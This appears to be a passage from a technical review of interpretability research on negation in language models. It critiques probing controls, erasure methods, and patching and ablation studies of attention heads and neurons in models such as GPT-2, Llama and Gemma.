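| The activation contains the information that the sentence is true. | Compare the probe with one trained on random labels and with one trained on an untrained network, and rule out other cues. |
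| The model computed this in order to process the negation. | Check whether equally pointless information is just as readable, or whether networks that don't need the information contain it too. |
| The model's answer depends on it. | Remove or change the information and see what happens to the answer. |

### Probes that memorise

Part of a probe's success may come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. Such a probe could identify the word "dog" and memorise that it is usually a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations contain no information about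 these tags, so the probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the large network could have done so mostly by memorizing. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes are still the more selective kind on modern language models, which supports using them, as most of the experiments on truth do.

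A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real task, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Any tag is easier to memorise when the activation clearly identifies the word, so the score partly depends on the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for how difficult it is for the probe to predict them.

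A control task for negation must assign its random labels to something that recurs across sentences, such as the country. If every sentence got its own random label, the probe would score 50% on new sentences whatever its capacity, because the training labels would not help it predict the new ones. An experimenter could instead label every sentence about France "1" and every sentence about Australia "0", then test the probe on new sentences about the same countries. A high score would show that the probe can recognise countries and memorise a label for each.

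*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to test whether its probes were only detecting position. The probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might be detecting only the position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. The equivalent for negation would be to shuffle the truth labels separately within the affirmative and the negated sentences.

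### Networks that have learned nothing

Training a probe on a network with random weights can also show what the probe itself contributes. Bao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about classes of animals. They trained probes on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
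| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (another linear method) | 0.50 | 1.0 |

This is good evidence that the probes did not construct the truth direction themselves. But it covers only affirmative statements, on one topic and at one layer, so it is not direct evidence about negated ones.

The same test is much less informative for polarity. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and found that a probe could still detect the word "not", although a truth probe no longer worked. Even in a scrambled network, "not" always starts from the same vector, and traces of that vector reach the full stop. A polarity probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing about language.

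### Cues that go with the label

When a probe has high selectivity, the activations may still encode something other than the intended property that correlates with the label. Testing with random labels or random weights would not necessarily reveal this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property.

A probe can seem to detect a type of reasoning when it is detecting the format of the task. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, layout and number of answer options.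 When Sahoo and colleagues subtracted whatever they could predict from the source of the question, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The paper concludes that the model has no separate geometry for each type of reasoning, but the experiment can't show this. Every deductive question came from one benchmark and every inductive question from another, so labeling the questions by source is the same as labeling them by type of reasoning. Subtracting the source would therefore also have removed any real representation of the type of reasoning. The result does show that the probe's original 100% score was not evidence of separate geometries, since a probe for the source would get the same score. A better experiment would put all three types of reasoning in the same format.

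Experimenters can do this with negation because they can write the sentences themselves. The main cues to control are sentence length, the word "not" and an unequal share of true negated sentences. Test sentences like the earlier ones about the museum control for the first two.

Even when all four kinds of sentence are present, a probe's score can be misleading if the share of true sentences differs between affirmative and negated ones. Suppose 80 of 100 affirmative sentences are true but only 20 of 100 negated ones. A probe that labels every affirmative sentence true and every negated one false is right 160 times out of 200. Its AUROC is also 0.8, which looks respectable for a truth probe, although it uses no information about any city. Its AUROC on the negated sentences alone would be 0.5.

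Individual words can be cues too. China has disproportionately many large cities, so Marks had to make sure that "contains the word China" did not predict truth in the city sentences. Balancing the whole dataset isn't always enough, because a random split can unbalance the parts. If true sentences about India outnumber false ones in the training set, false ones must outnumber true ones in the test set, and a probe that has memorised "India means true" will do worse than chance. Marks gave this explanation when a reader asked why some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%. A score slightly below chance therefore isn't necessarily meaningful, but this effect can't account for the nearly complete reversals in the section on truth.

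Keeping each fact and its negation on the same side of the split also prevents the kind of memorisation that may have affected Bao and colleagues' transfer tests.

### Combinations with no apparent purpose

If a probe passes all these tests and ranks true sentences above false ones for both polarities, the network must have combined the core statement with the negation, since no linear probe could produce that ranking from the two separately. Marks's post weakens the further inference that the model has applied the negation.

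This combination is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things holds. A sentence is true if its core statement is true or it contains a "not", but not both. Marks wondered whether probes can also read combinations that models have no reason to compute. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city sentences and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained a probe to detect whether a sentence contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not".

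| Sentence | "Alice"? | "not"? | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Paris is in France. | no | no | no |
| Alice: The city of Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | no |

Linear probes at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B read the last column with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even though it has no obvious use. They did the same for every other such combination that Marks tried, including one that paired "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed", words taken from the kind of experiment that Farquhar and colleagues had used against CCS. Rohin Shah had suggested that probes could do this, and Marks had expected to refute the idea.

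In the network with shuffled weights, the probe for "exactly one of Alice and not" was at most 75% accurate. A probe can reach 75% by detecting "Alice or not", which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. So training produced the combination, and it would pass the random-weights test even though it has no apparent purpose. The truth of a negated sentence might likewise be a by-product of training that a probe can detect but the model never uses.

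The replies to the post offer several explanations. One commenter suggested that a model needs to combine features with "not" to handle negation, and may apply the same general operation to "Alice". Marks found this sensible but pointed out that it doesn't explain "true" and "banana". Another commenter proposed interference. If some of the attention heads that carry "Alice" also carry "not", they will carry "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and a probe can detect the difference. A third idea is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

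It is also unclear how general the finding is. A commenter who tried something similar on Amazon reviews, with a different model, could read the separate features with over 90% accuracy but the combination with at most 75%, a result the commenter called preliminary.

The best defence of truth probes is that a by-product should give a weaker signal than the features it comes from. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components of the activations, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar difference in a small artificial network, where a linear readout of the exclusive or needed weights as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for one of the original features. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal would tend to rely on the original feature.

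The truth of negated sentences seems to be represented more strongly than such a faint by-product would be. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general truth direction t_G eventually explained more variance than t_P, which tracks the core statement. Marks's own transfer tests also support this. If the combination of truth with another feature is as strong as truth itself, a truth probe trained with that other feature held fixed should drop to chance when it changes, just as an affirmative-trained probe does when t_G and t_P are equally long. A truth probe trained on sentences beginning "Alice:" worked well on those beginning "Bob:", so the combination of truth with the speaker's name must be weak. The same kind of probe transferred much less well from affirmative to negated sentences. The network therefore treats "not" differently from an irrelevant name, which is some evidence that it does more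 than combine every feature with every other, but this difference in strength doesn't show what the combination is for.

### Information a task never needed

A more direct test of whether a network encodes information for use in its task compares networks trained with and without a need for that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed all the networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present.

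The probes did about equally well either way. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.4% after ordinary training and 82.2% when tense had been useless in training. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a separate comparison on the full training set, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. That is still better than chance, and in artificial tasks Ravichander and colleagues found that networks even encoded properties distributed through the data as random noise.

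These were small networks of an older kind than today's language models, and tense is easy to read from the form of a verb. No single word shows whether a negated sentence is true, so a network is less likely to preserve that information by accident. To test this, researchers could train one network on data where "not" changes the right answer and a second on data where it never does. If a probe could read the truth of negated sentences equally well from both, its success would be little evidence of why the first network computed it. Researchers can't run this test on an existing chatbot, because its training data contains countless negations that matter.

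### Erasing the information

Even information that a model computed for a purpose may play no part in a given answer. To find out whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased information from BERT's final activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. A probe gives a direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, and the following step removes everything that lies along it:

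h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Any large change to the activations can harm a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Erased property | Probe's accuracy | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
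|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified where phrases begin far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing them. They still see a use for probing, which can help researchers choose which properties are worth erasing.

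### How erasure misleads

Erasing information from a model's activations can make that information look important when it isn't. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. For grammatical relations, the method had removed 779 directions, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so little information of any kind can have survived.

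They got clearer results from mean projection, which removes only the direction from the average of each class to the average of the rest. Erasing the 45 parts of speech this way lowered BERT's accuracy to 65.4%, while removing as many random directions left it at 93.9%. When they restored the correct parts of speech and retrained the model's last step, accuracy recovered to 96.8%, so the missing information could account for the loss. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about the property, performed about as well.

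Even a precise erasure method depends on the labels it is given. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that probes almost inevitably use features that merely correlate with the concept, so erasing what a probe finds can remove those features too. If the negated sentences in the labeled data are always longer than the affirmative ones, erasing "polarity" will also erase some information about length.

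The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model doesn't use the information because deleting the probe's direction does no damage. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains this with an activation that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. A model that uses the second copy will carry on as before, while one that uses the first may fail. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows what the model would do without it.

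Jiang found both patterns in small networks. A transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested lost close to a third of its accuracy when the probe's direction was deleted, yet a new probe still had perfect accuracy. Other networks were trained on parity, a task in which each 1 in a string flips the answer, much as each "not" flips a truth value. They lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted, so they seemed not to need the information. But after Jiang removed up to 100 directions one by one, four of the five types of network lost 78 to 97% of their accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 2.4%.

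For the fifth type, the average loss was 46%, and in one run the erasure succeeded but the network still solved the task. It may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read, or it may not have needed the answer at that layer. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best is often not the one where deleting its direction does the most harm. On the bracket task in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the probe worked best at layer 11, while deletion did the most harm at layer 7. Most truth probes in earlier sections used the layer where truth was easiest to read, which may not be the layer where the model would rely on it.

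Mean projection would avoid the problem in Jiang's example, because the averages for the two values of y differ equally in both entries. Removing the direction of that difference leaves (0, 0). But this is not enough for truth under negation. Erasing t_G leaves t_P and the "not" in place, and later layers could combine them again, so the model might still answer correctly even though it normally relies on t_G. Other tokens may also carry a copy of the information, which attention can bring back after the erasure.

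General damage is a crude measure, and negation allows a more specific prediction. If a model depends on polarity to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", erasing polarity should make it name amphibians and leave its completions of the affirmative version unchanged. If the model produces nonsense instead, the erasure probably removed more than the negation.

Steering experiments need the same comparison with random directions. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B from one type of reasoning towards another, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the direction between the two types' averages, which gives the reported p-value of 0.286. Most of the causal experiments on negation use patching, which avoids deletion.

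### A checklist for negation probes

1. Use equal numbers of true and false sentences in each polarity, and report the scores for affirmative and negated sentences separately. Otherwise a probe that only detects "not" can pass for a truth probe.
2. Vary the length, and include sentences in which "not" applies to something other than the main claim. Otherwise a polarity probe may be counting words.
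3. Keep each fact, with its negation, on one side of the split between training and test sentences, so that the probe can't reuse a memorised pair.
4. Train the same probe on random labels for something that recurs, such as the country, and on a network with random weights. These show how much the probe can learn without the model's help.
5. Probe for a pointless combination, such as "exactly one of Alice and not", and compare its strength with that of the truth signal. If they are similar, the truth of negated sentences may be a by-product too.
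6. After erasing a direction, train a new probe on what remains. If it still succeeds, the damage says nothing about whether the model needs the information.
7. Compare every erasure or steering vector with random directions, and predict the specific wrong answer in advance, because almost any large change to the activations can make a model worse.

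## How the network carries out negation

A model may answer "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" and "Paris" to the negated question. Researchers use interventions such as patching and ablation to find which computations between the word "not" and the output cause the difference.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an early experiment of this kind, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*). Their dataset, MoNLI, tests how negation interacts with the relation between a specific word and a more general one. Running is a kind of moving, so "The dog is running" implies "The dog is moving". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the inference.

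| First sentence | Second sentence | Word relation | "not"? | Does the second follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is running. | The dog is moving. | specific to general | no | yes |
| The dog is not running. | The dog is not moving. | specific to general | yes | no |
| The dog is moving. | The dog is running. | general to specific | no | no |
| The dog is not moving. | The dog is not running. | general to specific | yes | yes |

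An algorithm for this task can work out how the two words are related and reverse the result if the sentences contain "not". Models trained on general-purpose inference datasets failed systematically on the negated examples, and further training on MoNLI corrected this. Geiger and colleagues then asked whether their best model, based on BERT, had learned this algorithm or got the same answers another way.

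Their probe results were consistent with the algorithm. For stronger evidence, they used interchange interventions, a form of patching. Suppose some group of activations stores the word relation. If we copy those activations from a run on the third row of the table into a run on the second, the second run then combines "not" with a general-to-specific relation, as in the last row, so the model should answer "yes". The correct answer for both original inputs is "no", so activations that merely pushed the model towards "no" could not produce this result.

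Geiger and colleagues found that the model's behaviour under intervention matched the algorithm only on subsets of MoNLI, hence the word "partially" in their title. The model had also been trained on this exact task. Chatbots learn negation mostly from ordinary text, and later experiments have examined how "not" changes the next word a model predicts rather than how it classifies an inference.

### Disabling attention heads in GPT-2 Small

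*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* looked for the attention heads that handle negation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The researchers wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, on subjects such as capital cities, abilities and jobs. Their Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the probability of the same target word t after the affirmative beginning of a sentence (a) and after the negated one (n):

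NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

A negative score counts as correct processing of the negation, and a positive score counts as a failure. Average scores ranged from −2.26 for sentences about driving vehicles to 3.76 for sentences about what someone likes.

This convention is only right for some target words. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not" with these probabilities:

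| Target | After "is" | After "is not" | NES | Verdict under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | failure |
| Berlin | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.10 | success |

We would want both changes from a model that processes the "not", but the score counts the first as a failure because the definition requires only that the target be the same after both beginnings. The failure rates mentioned earlier, including the 100% for capital cities, therefore don't clearly show that the model ignored the negation. Comparing two answers, one correct for each version of the prompt, avoids this problem.

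For the interventions, the researchers used 1,340 pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", split equally among five negations. They took activations from the last token of the affirmative beginning and patched them into the run on the negated one. Patching had the largest effect in layers 4 and 5, where two heads had especially large effects. The researchers then ablated the most influential heads by setting their outputs to zero. On 402 pairs not used to select the heads, this raised the average NES for all five negations, whereas ablating random heads had little effect.

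The researchers then ran what they call a rescue. A rescue normally puts the removed activations back to check that the original behaviour returns. They instead inserted activations from the affirmative run, and the NES rose further. They interpret this as a drift towards the affirmative sentence, but such a drift should have lowered the NES. Replacing every activation with its affirmative counterpart would have made the two probabilities equal and the NES 0, and the average for ability sentences was 0.96 before any intervention.

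The effect was much smaller on xNot360, an outside benchmark of 360 sentence pairs, and in the opposite direction. Ablation lowered the average NES from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue raised it to 0.764. The 0.007 drop changes the ratio of the two probabilities by less than 1%. The researchers suggest that the heads promote familiar facts in the researchers' templates but respond more to words like "not" in natural text.

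The experiments indicate that a few heads in the middle layers influence how GPT-2 Small's predictions differ between affirmative and negated sentences, but they don't establish that these heads carry out negation. GPT-2 Small may also be a poor model in which to look for a negation mechanism, because Tariq and colleagues found its accuracy on logic tasks close to random.

### Suppression or construction

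Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could complete a prompt of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "A material that is not a gas at room temperature is". Under suppression, the model raises the scores of materials in general, such as iron, wood and helium, and then lowers the scores of gases such as helium. Under construction, it first forms a representation of what "not a gas" means, such as "solid", and this representation raises the scores of iron and wood.

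Either process could produce "iron", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Earlier research on other tasks found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which makes suppression plausible. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience research in support of construction. A model could also do both at once, raising the score of "solid" while lowering the score of "gas".

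### Where the negated phrase reaches the answer

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the end of the phrase Y carries information about "not". This information can affect the answer only if attention moves it to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Zhou and colleagues used two interventions to find the layers where this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

One method is path patching, which changes a component's output while limiting the routes by which the change can spread. The researchers first recorded what each layer's attention adds to the last token for the affirmative prompt (with "indeed") and for the negated one. They then ran the negated prompt again, but in a few neighbouring layers, for example 12 to 14, they replaced what attention adds with the values recorded for the affirmative prompt. In all other layers, they kept the attention weights,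 which determine how much each head draws from each token, at their values for the negated prompt. This prevented later heads from attending to different words, while still letting the MLPs respond to the change.

If the model prefers "frog" to "dog" as an animal that is not an amphibian after the patch, the replaced layers affected the answer. The patch removes information about "not an amphibian" and adds information from the prompt about animals that are amphibians, and either could have caused the change.

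The other intervention only removes information. Within a window of neighbouring layers, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and to the start-of-prompt marker, which carries no information about the question. In Llama, these two positions already receive 79.5% of the last token's attention, so the restriction should disrupt the model less than switching attention off completely.

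Blocking attention around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Path patching identified the same layers, and the results for Mistral-7B were similar. Blocking attention slightly later, around layer 17, raised accuracy instead, because some late heads push the model towards the wrong answer. Both experiments compared the average scores of several correct answers with those of several incorrect ones, so that the results would not depend on one particular word.

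### Reading attention outputs as words

These interventions show where the information arrives but not what it consists of. To find out, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens. A model's last step turns an activation into word scores, and the logit lens applies that step directly to the output of a single component. The result shows which words' scores the component raises and lowers.

Attention in the middle layers raised the score of "solid" for prompts with "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". To count these cases, Zhou and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring tokens from the attention output in each of layers 10 to 18 and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which of them were related to "not Y". It found at least one in over 80% of the prompts. When they repeated this with the lowest-scoring tokens, it found words related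 to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", in over 30% of the prompts. They conclude that the models use both processes but rely more on construction.

The 80% is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the annotator would find a match by chance. Each prompt yields up to 90 tokens, and one related token counts as a match. The instructions exclude doubtful cases, but a worked example accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", because something that doesn't decompose remains. Zhou and colleagues report neither a human check of the labels nor a comparison with affirmative prompts. If the annotator also found "solid" in the outputs for materials that are gases, the word would be weak evidence about negation.

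Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. The number of matches peaked at layer 14, where blocking attention also did the most damage, and random matches should not follow that pattern.

The difference between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence about the relative importance of the two processes. The percentages count prompts with at least one suitable word and don't measure how far the model raises or lowers that word's score. More words are also incompatible with being in Asia than are closely related to Asia, so the annotator has more chances to find evidence of construction.

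Zhou and colleagues also traced what happens after layer 14 in Llama. They looked for MLPs whose output favours the correct negated answer more in the normal negated run than in either the affirmative run or a run with blocked attention. Most of these MLPs were in layers 17 to 25. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that turn a general concept into possible answers. For example, after attention had promoted "solid", a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". For operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

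These examples fit construction well, but they are a small selection. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable ones, spread over eight prompts. They could not make sense of most of the words that these features lowered.

### From "not" through the category words

Yoon and colleagues studied negated questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", that have a specific answer without the negation. They mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3-12B. They traced only cases in which the model changed its answer to something suitable, such as another city, because a failed case might not involve the full mechanism.

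They divided the prompt into the negation, the words that specify the category of answer ("the capital of"), the words that identify the original answer ("Spain"), and the rest. They then patched only what attention carries from one group of words to another, in windows of four layers. To measure the effect, they took the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original one, which we can call the gap g. The effect of an intervention on the negated prompt is

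shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original)

Suppose the gap is 4 for the negated question, favouring "Paris", and −6 for the original, favouring "Madrid". Negation has changed the gap by 10 units. A patch that reduces the gap from 4 to 2.5 undoes 1.5 of those units, a shift of 15%.

| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to the category words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
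| category words to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| remaining words to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the final token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the final token | – | 1.3% at most |

The direct route from "not" to the final token has little effect. Instead, the network seems to combine "not" with "the capital of" in early layers, and later attention carries the result to the final token. The remaining words had as large an effect as the category words, so the category words are not the only intermediate stop. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from a separate intervention, so the figures together do not prove that the information follows a single path.

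The effect of "Spain", by contrast, came mostly from the attention weights when these and the information at "Spain" were altered separately. So negation mainly reduces how much the final token attends to "Spain", and has little effect on the information there.

*How Language Models Compute Negation* describes much the same sequence in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, including the reduced attention to the subject. The findings overlap so much that it may be an earlier version of the study by Yoon and colleagues, who don't cite it. Without evidence that a separate group did the work, it should not count as independent confirmation.

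### A shared signal at the final token

The information that reaches the final token might already specify "Paris", or it might be a general signal to change the answer. Yoon and colleagues compared how negation shifts the final token's activation across questions with different answers. The shifts point in similar directions, although unusually large entries in Gemma's activations may inflate the cosine similarity of 0.853 reported earlier. An intervention is a better test of whether the shared part of these shifts affects the answer.

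Subtracting the average shift from only the final token's activation restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases around layer 25. It also moved the outputs of later attention and MLP layers back towards their values for the question without "not". A single vector shared by all questions therefore carries a substantial part of the effect of negation in this model.

The result is much weaker in other model families. For more detailed tests, Yoon and colleagues used one fixed layer in each model, which was not always the best layer.

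| Model | Layer | Original answer before subtraction | Original answer after subtraction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

For Llama, the choice of layer explains much of the difference. The effect peaks at layer 13, and in another experiment, on factual questions only, subtracting the direction at layer 14 gave a shift of 21.0%. In Qwen, subtracting it at layer 16 gave a shift of only 5.0%. Either negation has less of a shared direction in Qwen, or other parts of the network compensate when that direction is subtracted.

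### Three kinds of component

Yoon and colleagues next looked in Gemma 3-12B for the attention heads and MLP neurons that respond to the signal. They ranked heads by how much negation changed their attention, and neurons by how much the change in their activity seemed to favour the new answer. They describe three kinds of component.

Some attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly under negation. When the model answers successfully, one head in layer 31 gives "Spain" and similar words 36.3% of its attention in the original question but only 8.6% in the negated one. Other heads attend more to the category words and raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Some neurons raise particular candidates, such as "Paris" among the capitals.

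Yoon and colleagues tested these components by running the model on the negated question with the components set to their values from the original question. The middle columns show how much this changed the natural logarithm of each answer's probability.

| Components restored | Original answer | New answer | Shift | Shift with random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
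| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The selected components matter, but restoring all of them reverses only about a third of the change that negation makes. No single head accounts for much of the change. Restoring only what the layer-31 head draws from words like "Spain" gave a shift of 0.8%.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the shared signal acts through the selected heads and neurons. On factual questions, subtracting the signal restored the original answer in 56.6% of cases, but in only 17.4% when they also held these components at their values for the negated question. Much of the signal's effect therefore passes through them. The effects were smaller in the other three models, but in each one the selected components had a larger effect than random ones.

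The roles are less distinct than the three descriptions suggest. When Yoon and colleagues removed the output of one category-supporting head in layer 25, the original answer, "Madrid", became about four times as probable and the new answer about 40% less probable. Removing a head that only supported the category should have made both answers less probable, so this head also lowers the probability of "Madrid" in the negated question.

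The neurons that supposedly promote an alternative answer also act largely by making the original answer less likely. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation makes to the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the new answer fell by 1.06. The new answer may have had little room to rise because the model already preferred it, but promotion alone would not have lowered it.

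### Separating the category from the choice of answer

An activation that helps the model name a city must carry at least two kinds of information: that the answer should be a city, and which city to prefer. Yoon and colleagues separated them using Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that Geiger, Potts and others developed after the MoNLI study. An ordinary interchange intervention copies a whole activation, whereas DAS searches for a small part of it that has a specified effect. If the columns of U are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and h(x) is the activation for prompt x, the intervention is

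h′ = h(x) + UUᵀ(h(x′) − h(x))

Multiplying an activation by UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies along the columns of U. The swap replaces this part with the corresponding part of the activation from the other prompt, x′, and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts U until the swap changes the model's output as intended.

To find the directions for the choice of answer, Yoon and colleagues paired questions of the same type, such as the capital of Spain and the capital of France, and trained U so that the swap would turn "Madrid" into "Paris". To find the directions for the category, they paired questions with different types of answer and trained U to make any answer of the other type more likely. They used four directions for each. For cities in Gemma 3-12B, swapping the directions for the choice of answer moved the model's preference 32.2% of the way to the other city, compared with 0.1%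 for random directions.

Yoon and colleagues learned both sets of directions without any negated questions, so the directions were not tailored to negation. When they compared the activations for original and negated questions, the activations changed a lot along the directions for the choice of answer and much less along those for the category. This fits the observation that models usually replace a city with another city. It doesn't prove that the model still uses the category directions under negation, because the researchers tested the effect of those directions only on questions without "not".

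Within a category, negation tended to shift the model's choice of answer in a similar direction whatever the original answer was. It moved the model towards the answer it gives most often to negated questions of that type. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with research suggesting that people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. If the model did the same, the direction should depend more on which answer it is excluding, such as Madrid or Rome.

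### Why the two studies weigh suppression differently

Zhou and colleagues give construction the larger role, while Yoon and colleagues treat suppression of the original answer as central. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a | What is not the capital of Spain? |
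| What the answer must avoid | a whole group, named in the prompt | one answer, which the model has to recall |
| Main models | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, base versions | Gemma 3-12B, instruction-tuned |
| Cases used to trace the mechanism | successes and failures | successes only |
| Vocabulary readings | output for the negated prompt alone | outputs for both prompts and their difference |

Some negated phrases have a positive counterpart, such as "inland" for "not near the ocean" or "solid" for "not a gas". "Not the capital of Spain" has none, since it fits every other city. The model can construct little beyond "some city", but it has one obvious answer to suppress, Madrid. Madrid doesn't appear in the question, so the model can avoid recalling it by attending less to "Spain".

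The methods would also give different results on the same prompt. A head might raise the score of "Madrid" by 5 in the original question and by 1 in the negated one. Yoon and colleagues compare the two runs, so they would find a drop of 4. Zhou and colleagues look only at the negated run, where the head still raises "Madrid" slightly, so "Madrid" would not be among the lowest-scoring words. Their count would include only heads that push a word's score down, not heads that merely raise it less. Their figure of just over 30% may therefore understate how common suppression is.

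Conversely, some of what they count as construction may be the promotion of a default answer. When attention raises "America" for "not in Asia", the model may have computed which places lie outside Asia, or it may promote "America" whenever it has to name a different place. Changing Y while keeping X the same would help distinguish these explanations. If the model builds a representation of "not Y", the concept it promotes should change when "not in Asia" becomes "not in America" or "not in Europe", whereas a default answer would stay the same, even for "not in America".

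The effect of model choice is harder to assess because neither study used the other's prompts. Both tested Llama 3.1-8B, though in different versions. Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 14 mattered most for negated prompts, and Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the shared signal had its largest effect at layer 13. Both results therefore indicate that negation reaches the final token just before the middle of the network, even though the prompts and interventions differed.

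## Why models still get negation wrong, and what corrects it

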